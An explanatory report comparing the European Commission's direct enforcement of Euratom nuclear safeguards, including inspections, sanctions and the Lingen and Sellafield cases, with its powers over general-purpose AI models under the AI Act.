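# Central and national enforcement of technology rules in the European Union, from Euratom to the AI Act

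## Who can enforce a region's common rules?

The European Union (EU) is a group of 27 countries, called member states, that make common laws on matters such as trade, data protection and product safety. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes these laws. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the directly elected Parliament adopt them. The Court of Justice rules on disputes about them. A regulation applies in full across the EU. The European Union's *Types of legislation* gives the example of the regulation that ended travellers' phone roaming charges. A directive sets a goal and leaves each member state to write its own law to reach it.

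Neither kind of law by itself determines who checks that firms obey, but the member states normally do. According to the European Commission's *Implementing EU law*, national agencies and regulators apply the rules, while the Commission publishes guidance, monitors the results and acts against states that fall short. It does so through the infringement procedure, a legal action against the state that can end with the Court of Justice imposing a financial penalty. The Commission therefore normally influences firms only through national governments. If a national inspectorate ignores a factory that sells dangerous machines, the Commission can sue the state, but it has no general right to send its own staff into the factory.

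Nuclear energy is an early exception. Six states founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, by a treaty signed in Rome in March 1957. Euratom is legally separate from the EU, but the same institutions run both, so the Commission is also Euratom's executive. On Euratom matters, however, the Parliament has only a right to give its opinion, as Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, notes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). Commission inspectors may enter nuclear plants, and the Commission may penalise their operators. In *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, Kilb (2015) considered these powers comparable only to those in EU competition law. Laws on online platforms and AI have since given the Commission comparable powers, but few other laws do.

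### Four arrangements

Under direct enforcement, a regional body uses its own staff to investigate and penalise firms. Competition law is the familiar example. EUbusiness' *Regulations, Directives and other acts* cites the Commission's fine on Microsoft for abusing its dominant market position. The Commission addressed that decision to the company without going through a national authority.

Under national enforcement, each member state's authorities apply the common rules on their own territory. For example, someone who thinks a shop has misused their personal data can complain to the data protection authority in their own country, and the French, Irish and Polish authorities all apply the same regulation, the GDPR. In cases that cross borders, the authorities concerned must cooperate under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", and a European board issues guidance and opinions, according to *Enforcement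 of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026).

Under split enforcement, the law assigns some firms or products to the regional body and the rest to national authorities. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, broadly works this way. The Commission leads enforcement for very large platforms and search engines, while national coordinators, such as Germany's Federal Network Agency, supervise smaller ones. Firms have reason to dispute which group they fall into. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando, for example, both challenged their classification as very large platforms (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024, *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*).

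In a mixed team, regional and national officials supervise the same firm together under one lead. Such teams have supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014. The team for a big German bank, for example, combines European Central Bank staff with officials from the German supervisors, and a European Central Bank official leads it.

Few fields are enforced only centrally or only nationally. National competition authorities apply EU competition law alongside the European Commission, and EU bodies that enforce rules directly often rely on local officials for practical help.

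### Nuclear material and AI models

Euratom safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the Commission checks that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its declared use. Article 77 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) also makes the Commission responsible for any safeguards commitments Euratom has made to other countries or international organisations. National regulators supervise reactor safety, which is separate from safeguards.

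The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, covers AI systems and general-purpose AI models on the EU market. It binds providers based inside or outside the EU, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act bans some practices and sets duties for others according to their risk.

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products. Examples include the models in OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini series. Some are classified as models with systemic risk because of their capabilities, and their providers have extra duties, including risk assessment and model evaluation. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. According to Novelli and colleagues, the Commission can also classify a model below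 that threshold as systemically risky, and they expect providers to contest such decisions.

An AI system is high-risk if it is meant for a use that the AI Act lists as risky, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work.

One product can involve several of these roles. Suppose a software firm builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of another company's general-purpose model, and a hospital uses the tool to hire nurses. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is responsible for the model. The tool is a high-risk system, the software firm is its provider and the hospital is its deployer. Both the firm and the hospital come under a national market surveillance authority,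 which checks products already on the market and can restrict or withdraw them. If the model's developer had also built the tool, the AI Office would supervise the tool as well. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, set this division of responsibility when it amended the Act in July 2026. The hospital would remain under national supervision in either case.

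### Verifying an agreement on AI

States that made an international agreement to limit AI would also have to decide who checks compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow the rules they have agreed on. One of its examples is a rule that developers must test future frontier models for how much they would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing a model widely. A state that limits its AI development while its rivals continue may fall behind them, so each state has reason to want evidence that the others are complying.

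Verifiers must confirm that developers are using large-scale computing as declared, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Euratom's routine is a better guide to the first task than to the second. Operators declare their nuclear material and installations, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. According to Mildenstein in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin, the regular programme does not include methods for discovering undeclared activity, such as sampling the environment for radioactivity.

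Before anyone can inspect, someone has to turn a broad aim into a claim that is true or false. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) treat this step as central in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. An inspector can't measure whether a developer has followed the instruction to "develop AI responsibly", but could check the claim that "this data centre has trained no model with more than a given number of operations". Possible methods include security features inside AI chips, sensors, interviews and protection for whistleblowers, but Baker and colleagues concede that many of the technical ones are unbuilt or untested.

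That leaves a lot of work for people on site, at least at first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), one of several proposals that rely on them, rates joint monitoring of whatever enters and leaves a data centre as highly feasible, with less than two years of preparation. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and would have inspectors confirm in person that chips stay switched off where other methods give too little assurance. Governments are far from adopting such measures. In *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, Sedensky (2026) reported that the two countries had proposed a system in September 2026 for flagging AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system does not need inspectors.

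Any inspectors could work for a global inspectorate, for national authorities or for a regional verification layer. A regional verification layer is a body that checks whether firms and states in its region keep the agreement, and it operates between them and any global inspectorate. Marzo (2025) names two precedents from nuclear safeguards. One is Euratom, and the other is ABACC, the joint agency through which Argentina and Brazil account for and control their nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the global nuclear inspectorate, works alongside both.

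One argument for a regional layer is legal. Euratom's safeguards are directly binding law in the member states, with a court to settle disputes, whereas the IAEA must negotiate an agreement with each state or group of states and has no standing court. A regional layer can also save effort. Before Brexit, Euratom and IAEA inspectors carried out some of their British inspections together, under agreements that avoided needless duplication, according to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections*.

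Trade may matter as much as either. The United States, the main supplier of nuclear material in the 1950s, required its exports to stay traceable and in civilian use, and Euratom's founders wrote safeguards into the treaty largely to secure those imports. A region that imports AI chips could have a similar motive today, since an exporter that can verify how buyers use its chips has less need to ban sales to whole countries.

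One objection to regional enforcement is that a region has an interest in finding its own firms innocent. In the nuclear case, IAEA inspectors still visit European plants as a second check, and Mildenstein records that they have made some unannounced inspections alone, without telling the Commission beforehand. A regional enforcer for AI would probably have to accept similar outside inspections if states outside the region were to believe its findings.

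### Four tests

Speed is the time an authority takes to act on a suspected breach, and it is measured in two ways. Both measures start on the day the authority first has grounds for suspicion. The first ends when its staff reach the site, the documents or the model, and the second ends when it issues a binding decision. Legal deadlines give only a rough idea of either. Under the Euratom Treaty, the President of the Court of Justice must rule within three days when someone opposes an inspection. The Digital Omnibus on AI gives the AI Office up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will take up a suspected breach. These deadlines cover different stages of a case, so they are not directly comparable. But a four-month delay could matter a great deal for AI. The large-scale computing that Baker and colleagues want to oversee involves thousands of chips running for several months,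 so an inspector who waited four months for a reply might arrive after the training had finished.

Expertise means qualified staff and the tools they need. A fair measure would compare the number of permanent staff who can do the technical work with the number of firms or models they supervise, and record whether they can run tests on their own equipment or must rely on the firm's results. The comparison between nuclear material and AI is weakest on expertise. An inspector can weigh and count uranium without being able to build a reactor, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that verifying a capability, unlike a physical check, requires an inspector as capable as the inspected. This is arguably too strong for simple claims about where chips are or whether they are running, but more convincing for claims about what a model can do.

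Uniformity means that authorities treat like cases alike in every member state. The best evidence would be pairs of similar cases from different states, compared by whether the authority opened an investigation, what it found and how large a fine it imposed. Where a law is too new for such comparisons, researchers can at least check whether each state has an authority in place. The AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact. In March 2026 the Commission's list included contact points for eight of the 27 states, by Marcelin's count. A state missing from the list may still have an authority, but it is hard to treat firms alike when some cannot tell which authority supervises them.

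National resistance consists of refusals, delays and exemptions. Exemptions are the easiest to count because they are written into the law. The Euratom Treaty bars inspectors from material that a state is processing for defence or holds in a military establishment, and the AI Office's exclusive powers do not cover certain systems, including some that police and border authorities provide. Refusals show up in court cases and blocked inspections. Delays are harder to interpret, since a government may miss a deadline because it objects to the law or because it cannot find the staff.

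The tests can conflict. A regional body with strong powers of entry should be quick and even-handed, but those are the powers that governments are most likely to resist, and a body may win them only by giving up access to the most sensitive sites. Consulting national authorities before acting may soften the resistance, though it takes time. Expertise also involves trade-offs, which Novelli and colleagues see even within a single country. A new AI agency could attract specialists but might know little about the industries it supervises. Banking regulators have long experience of testing machine-learning models in banks, but that experience may give them too narrow a view of AI.

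## How do Euratom's inspectors work?

Nuclear plant operators do most of the routine work in Euratom safeguards. They describe each installation to the Commission, measure the nuclear material inside it and report every change in the stock. Inspectors then check those reports on site. The legal basis is Chapter 7 (Articles 77 to 85) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, and a Commission regulation sets out the detailed rules.

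Operators send their reports directly to the Commission. Under Article 79, they must tell their national authorities what they have sent, but Mildenstein stresses in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin that the authorities have no right to intervene. A government that wanted to hide a shortage at a plant would therefore need the operator's help.

### Declarations and records

Under Article 78, anyone who sets up or runs an installation that uses nuclear material must declare its basic technical characteristics, such as its purpose, layout and capacity. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets the deadlines. A complete declaration must reach the Commission at least 200 days before the first nuclear material is due to arrive. The inspectors then have six months to send their first observations or ask for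 more information. If they used all of that time, the operator would have only about two weeks to make changes before the delivery. Operators of reactors, fuel factories and other larger installations must also send a preliminary declaration as soon as they have settled the main design options, when it is still cheap to move a wall or leave room for a camera.

The Commission must also approve, as far as safeguards require, the chemical techniques that plants use to reprocess spent fuel and so separate plutonium from it. Mildenstein points out that the IAEA has no such power over operators.

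The Commission uses the declaration to write rules for each plant, called "particular safeguard provisions". It must consult the operator and the member state closely, but it adopts the provisions itself, in a decision addressed to the operator. The provisions divide the plant into material balance areas, where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what remains. They also set the measuring points, the frequency of stocktaking, and surveillance arrangements such as seals and cameras.

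Small holdings carry lighter duties. The regulation measures size in effective kilograms, a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula is:

effective kilograms = mass in kilograms × enrichment²

Enrichment here is the share of the uranium made up of fissile isotopes, mainly uranium-235. At 4%, a typical level for reactor fuel, one effective kilogram is 625 kg of uranium (1 ÷ 0.04²). At 90%, which is suitable for weapons, it is about 1.2 kg. For natural uranium, which has a separate factor, it is ten tonnes. A site that never holds more than one effective kilogram can follow simpler rules, and holders of some small or static stocks may report once a year instead of monthly.

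Operators keep accounting records and operating records. Accounting records list every change in the stock and every measurement behind it, so that anyone can work out at any time how much material should be there. Operating records contain the evidence for those entries, including shipping documents, instrument calibrations, and notes on how staff investigated discrepancies. Operators must keep both for as long as they hold the material and normally for at least five years afterwards. Transport firms must exchange signed receipts, and brokers must keep the details of their contracts for five years.

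The operator must send the Commission a report on changes in the stock within 15 days of the end of each month, even if nothing has moved. If the operator believes that material has gone missing, or finds that a barrier has changed so that someone could remove material without permission, it must send a special report as soon as it becomes aware of the problem.

Under Article 80, the Commission may also require operators to store surplus fissile material under its supervision if they are neither using it nor ready to use it. The Commission must return the material promptly when they ask.

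### A balance in kilograms

Nuclear material accounting resembles a shop's stocktaking, except that no one can measure the stock exactly. The invented figures below cover one year in one material balance area of a fuel factory. The standard error is the typical size of the measurement error.

| Entry | Uranium (kg) | Standard error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, as measured | 400.0 | 0.3 |
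| Receipts | + 250.0 | 0.2 |
| Shipments | − 230.0 | 0.2 |
| Book inventory | 420.0 | |
| Closing stock, as measured | 419.2 | 0.3 |
| Material unaccounted for | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The book inventory is the last measured stock, adjusted for every recorded change since. The physical inventory is what staff find when they measure the stock again. The difference between the two is the material unaccounted for, in this case a shortfall of 0.8 kg.

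That need not mean that anyone has taken uranium. Scales drift, samples vary, and some powder stays in the pipes. If the four measurement errors are independent, the standard error of the whole balance is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.51 kg

If no uranium were missing and the errors followed a bell curve, the balance would be within about 1 kg of zero in 95% of years. A shortfall of 0.8 kg is therefore unremarkable, but it does not prove that all the uranium is there, because a theft of 0.8 kg would most likely produce the same result.

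Losses are harder to detect in larger plants. A factory that handled a hundred times as much uranium with the same percentage errors would have a standard error of 51 kg, so a loss of 80 kg could be mistaken for measurement error. For uranium enriched to 4%, 80 kg is only 0.13 effective kilograms, but 80 kg of plutonium is 80 effective kilograms. A plant that handles plutonium in bulk therefore needs much more precise measurements.

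Systematic errors, which repeat, can be more troublesome than random ones. If a plant receives 250 kg of uranium a year and the scale for incoming drums always reads 0.1% too high, its books gain 0.25 kg a year that does not exist. After ten years the apparent losses add up to 2.5 kg. The regulation therefore requires operators to record estimates of both random and systematic errors, and to measure to the latest international standards or an equivalent quality.

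Power reactors are easier to check because their fuel comes in assemblies, which inspectors can identify and count one by one. Measurement error therefore cannot explain a missing assembly.

Operators must take stock every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between stocktakings, and send the results within 30 days. If someone removed material just after a stocktaking and falsified the books, the loss might not show up in the balance for more than a year. Inspections between stocktakings reduce that risk.

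### What changed in July 2025?

The present regulation took effect on 6 July 2025 and replaced one from 2005. A European Commission evaluation in 2022 had concluded that the old rules worked but had gradually become less effective. In its proposal, the Commission attributed the decline mostly to technological progress and changes in the nuclear industry over the previous 17 years.

The European Commission (2025) lists changes including lighter duties for small users, more electronic reporting, and questionnaires for types of plant that barely existed in 2005, such as deep repositories for spent fuel. The Commission also introduced "safeguards by design", meaning that before a plant is built, engineers consider how inspectors will work there. Mildenstein adds that the rules now cover more organisations, including those that run disposal and decommissioning sites.

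Operators must now report some plans earlier. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2005/302*, operators of new installations used to send information such as the owner, purpose and capacity at least 200 days before construction began. For larger installations, they must now send it as soon as they have it, and no later than their first application for a construction licence. The old deadline for reporting modifications was 30 days after completion, according to the same summary. Operators must now declare significant changes to a plant's purpose, type or layout at least 20 days before the work starts, so inspectors can see plans for a new access route before it is built.

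Another provision concerns waste. Material classed as waste can eventually leave the accounts, so whoever defines waste has some control over what inspectors check. Under the EU's separate laws on radioactive waste, member states directly influence what counts as waste. In the explanation of the proposal on EU Monitor, the Commission contrasts this with safeguards, where it acts itself and the definition must reflect the risk that someone could recover the material for another use.

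The member states still had a say in the regulation as a whole, because Article 79 requires the Council to approve it. Adoption took about 17 months, from the proposal in December 2023 to May 2025. The inspectors' right of entry did not change, since it comes from the treaty itself. Article 85 allows the Council to adapt the safeguards procedures when new circumstances require it, but only unanimously and on a proposal from the Commission.

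### What happens during an inspection?

The Commission recruits the inspectors itself. Before it sends an inspector to a member state for the first time, it must consult the government, and that consultation covers all the inspector's later assignments there. The treaty does not mention a national veto.

Inspectors who show their credentials have access "at all times" to all places and data, and to everyone whose job involves the material, equipment or installations under safeguards. They can enter a fuel store at night, copy figures from the stock database and question the technician who weighed a drum. They have this access only as far as safeguards require, so they could not use it to look into a company's taxes or its treatment of staff. The state may ask for its own officials to accompany the inspectors, but they must not delay or obstruct the work.

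During a visit, the inspectors check the operator's accounting system, go through the accounts and supporting documents, and verify the physical stock, according to the UK government's factsheet. At the fuel factory in the example, they might pick an entry for a 25 kg drum, find the delivery note, locate the drum and weigh it. If it weighed 15 kg, they would know something was wrong long before the next annual balance.

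Most operators know in advance when the inspectors are coming. Mildenstein explains that this lets operators adjust their schedules, and that diverting material is technically difficult anyway at many installations, such as power reactors. The treaty does not require notice, so the Commission can also arrive unannounced or with at most 48 hours' notice. It carried out 82 inspections of these two kinds in 2020 and 62 in 2021, according to its safeguards report for those years. The departure of the United Kingdom, where Euratom safeguards last applied in 2020, may explain part of the fall. These counts exclude planned inspections, which are the majority.

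France shows how a state can remain involved in a system aimed at operators. According to *Inspections*, part of the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, planned inspections begin with a formal notification, and France is the party inspected even when the site belongs to a company such as EDF. The Commission carries out far more inspections in France than the IAEA, which visits only certain civil installations and whose inspectors need accreditation from the French authorities.

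### What if someone refuses?

If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission must ask the President of the Court of Justice to order it, and the President has three days to decide. If delay is dangerous, for example because staff are already loading undeclared drums onto a lorry, the Commission may issue a written order itself, proceed with the inspection and seek the President's approval afterwards.

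In both cases, the authorities of the member state must then get the inspectors in, as the treaty gives the Commission no police. An operator that resists alone will face officers from its own country, but a government that sided with the operator could still keep the inspectors out. The Commission would then have to take legal action against the government.

Article 82 of the Euratom Treaty gives the Commission a fast way to act on infringements. Inspectors report any infringement to the Commission, which may issue a "directive" ordering the member state to end it by a set date. In this chapter of the treaty, a directive is an order to one government, not a general law for all 27 states. The Commission must inform the Council. If the state does not comply by the deadline, the Commission or any member state concerned may go straight to the Court of Justice.

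The usual infringement procedure is slower because the government must have a chance to answer the allegations before the case can go to court. Mildenstein takes the shortcut as evidence that the treaty's founders considered these cases urgent. But the shortcut saves time only before the case reaches the Court. The three-day limit applies to inspection orders, and Article 82 sets no deadline for a judgment against a state.

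### Sanctions on operators

The Commission can also act against the operator. Article 83 provides four sanctions, from the mildest to the harshest:

1. a warning;
2. the loss of special benefits, such as funding or technical help;
3. administration by an outside person or board for up to four months;
4. the withdrawal of some or all of the operator's nuclear material.

The list of sanctions contains no fines. The heaviest sanction, taking away nuclear material, could stop a plant from operating, since a fuel factory can't produce anything without uranium. Fissile material in the EU formally belongs to Euratom, and companies hold only the right to possess and use it, so taking it away is a smaller legal step than it sounds. Outside administration, by contrast, requires the Commission and the member state to agree on whom to appoint.

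A company's appeal to the Court of Justice automatically suspends the sanction, but the Commission or a member state concerned can ask the Court to enforce it immediately.

By Mildenstein's count, the Commission has imposed sanctions in eight cases.

| Year | Operator | State | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Advanced Nuclear Fuels | Germany | Administration |
| 1992 | UKAEA Dounreay | United Kingdom | Warning |
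| 1994 | Escuela Técnica Superior | Spain | Warning |
| 1994 | ATUE Cadarache | France | Warning |
| 1996 | Jenson Tungsten | United Kingdom | Warning |
| 1997 | Enusa Juzbado | Spain | Warning |
| 2005 | UKAEA Harwell | United Kingdom | Warning |
| 2006 | British Nuclear Group Sellafield | United Kingdom | Warning |

Seven of the eight sanctions were warnings, and the Commission did not publish the decisions on Cadarache and Harwell. It has never used Article 83 to withdraw nuclear material. The latest sanction on the list dates from 2006. The long gap since then could mean that operators comply, that inspectors settle problems informally, or that the Commission is reluctant to use its powers. The number of sanctions alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

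### The uranium that left Lingen by mistake

Only one operator, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, lost part of its independence. Its plant at Lingen, in northern Germany, made reactor fuel and had about 200 employees. Since 1979 it had received more than 350 consignments of uranium from its parent company in Richland, Washington State, and had returned the empty containers each time. According to the Court of Justice (1990), none of those shipments had involved a comparable error.

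On 8 May 1990, workers moved a pallet with two containers out of the store to remove one box of uranium. Someone then put the pallet outside by mistake, near the area for empty containers, and forgot about it. The containers still held three full boxes, with about 147 kg of low-enriched uranium, most of it enriched to 3.95%.

Three days later, another employee was preparing a shipment of 72 empty containers for Richland and loaded the forgotten pallet with them. The employee in charge saw labels warning of radioactive material but assumed from the containers' location that they were empty, and replaced the labels with ones marking them as empty. An ordinary haulage company drove the containers to Luxembourg airport that evening, and a cargo plane flew them to Seattle the next day. They reached Richland on 15 May, where a routine radiation check revealed the uranium. The seals on the boxes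 were intact, so nobody had removed any uranium on the way.

Richland told Lingen the same day, and Lingen told the Commission on 16 May. On 1 August the Commission decided that the company had broken its duties under Article 79 by exporting nuclear material without giving notice, failing to record the change in its stock, and keeping deficient operating records. The Commission placed the company under administration for four months, the maximum, but only in matters of safeguards. In a further decision on 20 August, it appointed the administrators to serve from 21 August to 21 December.

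The company asked the Court of Justice on 6 October to annul both decisions. It argued that it had already corrected the problem. Officials from the state of Lower Saxony had visited on 29 May and ordered tighter security, and the company had complied at once. It had also decided to mark emptied boxes individually and to check containers for radiation before they left. The company said the Commission could have sent inspectors instead of administrators if it still had doubts.

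The Commission replied that Lingen shipped containers so often that the mistake could easily happen again. It also wanted the administrators to help set up a computerised monitoring system and then report on how well it worked. Because the appeal suspended the sanction, the Commission asked the Court in November to enforce it immediately.

The Court did so on 7 December, when only two weeks of the four months remained. It relied on the fact that outsiders had found the uranium while the company was unaware that anything was missing. But the company had accepted that it needed better controls and did not object to the administrators staying until the end, so the order gives little guidance on how the Court would treat a firm that fought to keep administrators out. The Court's final judgment came on 21 January 1993, more than two and a half years after the shipment. Mildenstein cites that judgment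 in support of the Commission's power to punish past as well as continuing infringements.

The incident posed little nuclear threat, because the boxes held less than a fifth of an effective kilogram by the formula in today's regulation. The accounting failure was more serious. The plant's records showed the uranium in Lingen while it was crossing the Atlantic, and the monthly report would have repeated the error because nobody had recorded an export. The next stocktaking should have revealed a gap of that size, but by then a thief could have had the material for months.

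### The pond at Sellafield

At Lingen, the inspectors could go wherever they needed to. At Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England, high radiation and poor visibility prevented them from verifying how much nuclear material was in B30, one of the site's oldest storage ponds. The pond held spent fuel that had corroded under water for decades. In March 2004 the Commission used Article 82 against the United Kingdom and required the government to present a plan for the pond by June.

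The case shows a limit of the right of access to "all places". Inspectors can rely on that right when an operator refuses them entry, but it does not help them check fuel in a pond where nobody can see or safely handle it. A quick order from the Court would not have solved the problem either, because the remedy was years of engineering work. This explains why the Commission addressed the government and asked for a plan instead of demanding immediate entry.

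The Commission's warning in February 2006 was a separate step under Article 83, addressed to the site's operator, British Nuclear Group Sellafield. Within two years, the Commission had used its powers against both the state and the operator over the same site.

### Has there been no major diversion since 1958?

Kilb, writing from within Euratom in 2015, reported that no major case of diversion had been detected since the treaty came into force in 1958, and credited this to the Commission's powers of inspection, infringement proceedings and sanctions. If true, this would be strong evidence for direct enforcement, but the claim needs some care.

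One well-known case is hard to reconcile with Kilb's claim. In November 1968 the freighter *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp with about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate, supposedly for processing in Italy. The cargo never arrived, and most accounts say it went to Israel. The affair became public in 1977. The uranium was unenriched, so it was far from usable in a bomb, but 200 tonnes of concentrate is still roughly 17 effective kilograms by the present formula. The claim holds only if "major" excludes such a loss.

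Even without this case, a clean record would be strong evidence that no diversion had occurred only if inspectors were likely to catch one. Suppose someone initially puts the probability of a secret diversion at 10%. Finding none lowers that probability to about 1% if inspectors would catch nine diversions out of ten, but only to about 8% if they would catch two out of ten.

The chance of detection should be high for fuel assemblies at a power reactor, where inspectors can count every item, and for large losses at any declared plant that takes stock properly. It is lower for small amounts at a plant that handles powders and liquids in bulk, where a real loss can look like measurement error. It is very low for an undeclared workshop, since routine Euratom inspections cover only declared sites.

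The IAEA has better means of looking for undeclared activity. These come from the Additional Protocol, a supplement to the basic safeguards agreement, according to the *Implementation Progress Report 2025* (2025) by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. But the protocol entered into force for Euratom's members only in April 2004. For the first 46 years of the record, inspectors from both organisations had fewer ways of finding a hidden programme, so the fact that they found none in that period is weaker evidence than the fact that they have found none since.

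It is also hard to tell how much of the record is due to the inspectors. The non-nuclear members promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and most may never have wanted them. France and the United Kingdom did want them, but Euratom safeguards do not cover material in military use, so they had little need to divert civil material in secret. Their civil record would probably have been clean even under weaker inspections.

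## What can the AI Office do, and to whom?

Euratom's inspectors have the same basic powers at every civil nuclear plant, but the AI Office has one set of powers over general-purpose models and another over certain AI systems. The first set dates from the original AI Act of 2024, and the Digital Omnibus on AI rewrote the second in July 2026. AI Office officials can enter a company's offices to investigate a chatbot, but the Act gives them no such right when they investigate the model behind it.

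The AI Office is not a separate legal body. In the consolidated Act, every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its decisions are therefore Commission decisions, and a company that wants to overturn one must go to the Court of Justice.

### Powers over models

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. National authorities can ask it to step in when they need help with their own cases. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so for now the powers matter mainly for newer models.

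A case can start with the AI Office's own monitoring or with a complaint or alert from outside. A company that builds products on someone else's model can lodge a complaint if it explains which rule it thinks the provider has broken, and why. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. If panel members found that a new model gave novices real help with a biological weapon, they would describe the facts, give their reasons and name the provider's contact point. The Commission would not have to act on the alert, but if it did, it would first inform the AI Board, where each member state has a representative.

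Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that providers must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The title could mislead providers, because under EU competition law a company may decline to answer a "simple request". Every request under Article 91 is mandatory, and the Commission can fine a provider that fails to supply the information.

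After consulting the Board, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92, either to judge compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. It can request access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send the model questions and collect its answers, or through other technical means, including the source code.

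Article 93 then allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with the provider's duties, such as completing its documentation;
- action to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

Although the Act calls these measures requests, a provider that ignores one risks a fine. Oddly, the Act requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, but not before it can ask for the model to be withdrawn. The only general test is that the measure must be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably still need strong evidence for a withdrawal, because the provider could challenge it as disproportionate. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

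Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for breaking the rules on models, withholding or falsifying information, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a requested measure.

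Article 99 limits fines for small and medium-sized firms to the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, but Article 101, which covers fines over models, has no equivalent rule. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore in theory be fined €15 million over a model, but no more than €60,000 for most breaches involving an AI system. Fines must be proportionate, so a start-up is unlikely to receive the maximum, but the difference is hard to justify.

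### What may the evaluators see?

The Commission itself wrote the practical rules for these powers, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission may ask for access to everything the provider's own employees can see, including the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also ask to examine and change the model's internal state while the model is running. It can set a minimum speed for this access. Without one, a provider could allow only ten prompts a minute, and a test of a million prompts would take about ten weeks.

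The Commission may also require the provider to stop logging the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions and adjust the model to answer them well.

Outside evaluators must be independent of AI providers and keep what they learn confidential. To judge independence, the Commission looks at shared ownership, management and staff, and at any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. These checks protect the result, but some of the people who know the newest models best gained their experience working for the companies that make them.

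Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider receives the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the full file, and they may not share its contents with their client.

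The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time stops running while a case is before the Court.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures even before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. These measures include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination.

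Articles 88 to 94 do not mention interim measures. The Commission could argue that interim measures are an urgent form of the restrictions in Article 93. A provider could answer that a power to stop a product launch is too significant to create through an implementing regulation, which can only fill in the details of a law.

### What does the code of practice add?

The Act states the duties of model providers in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these duties into more specific commitments, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports that the AI Office expects providers that have not signed to comply with the three chapters by other means.

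The code has less legal force than a technical standard. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to the recitals, or explanatory notes, to the EU's amending regulation, codes of practice create no such presumption. The amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result.

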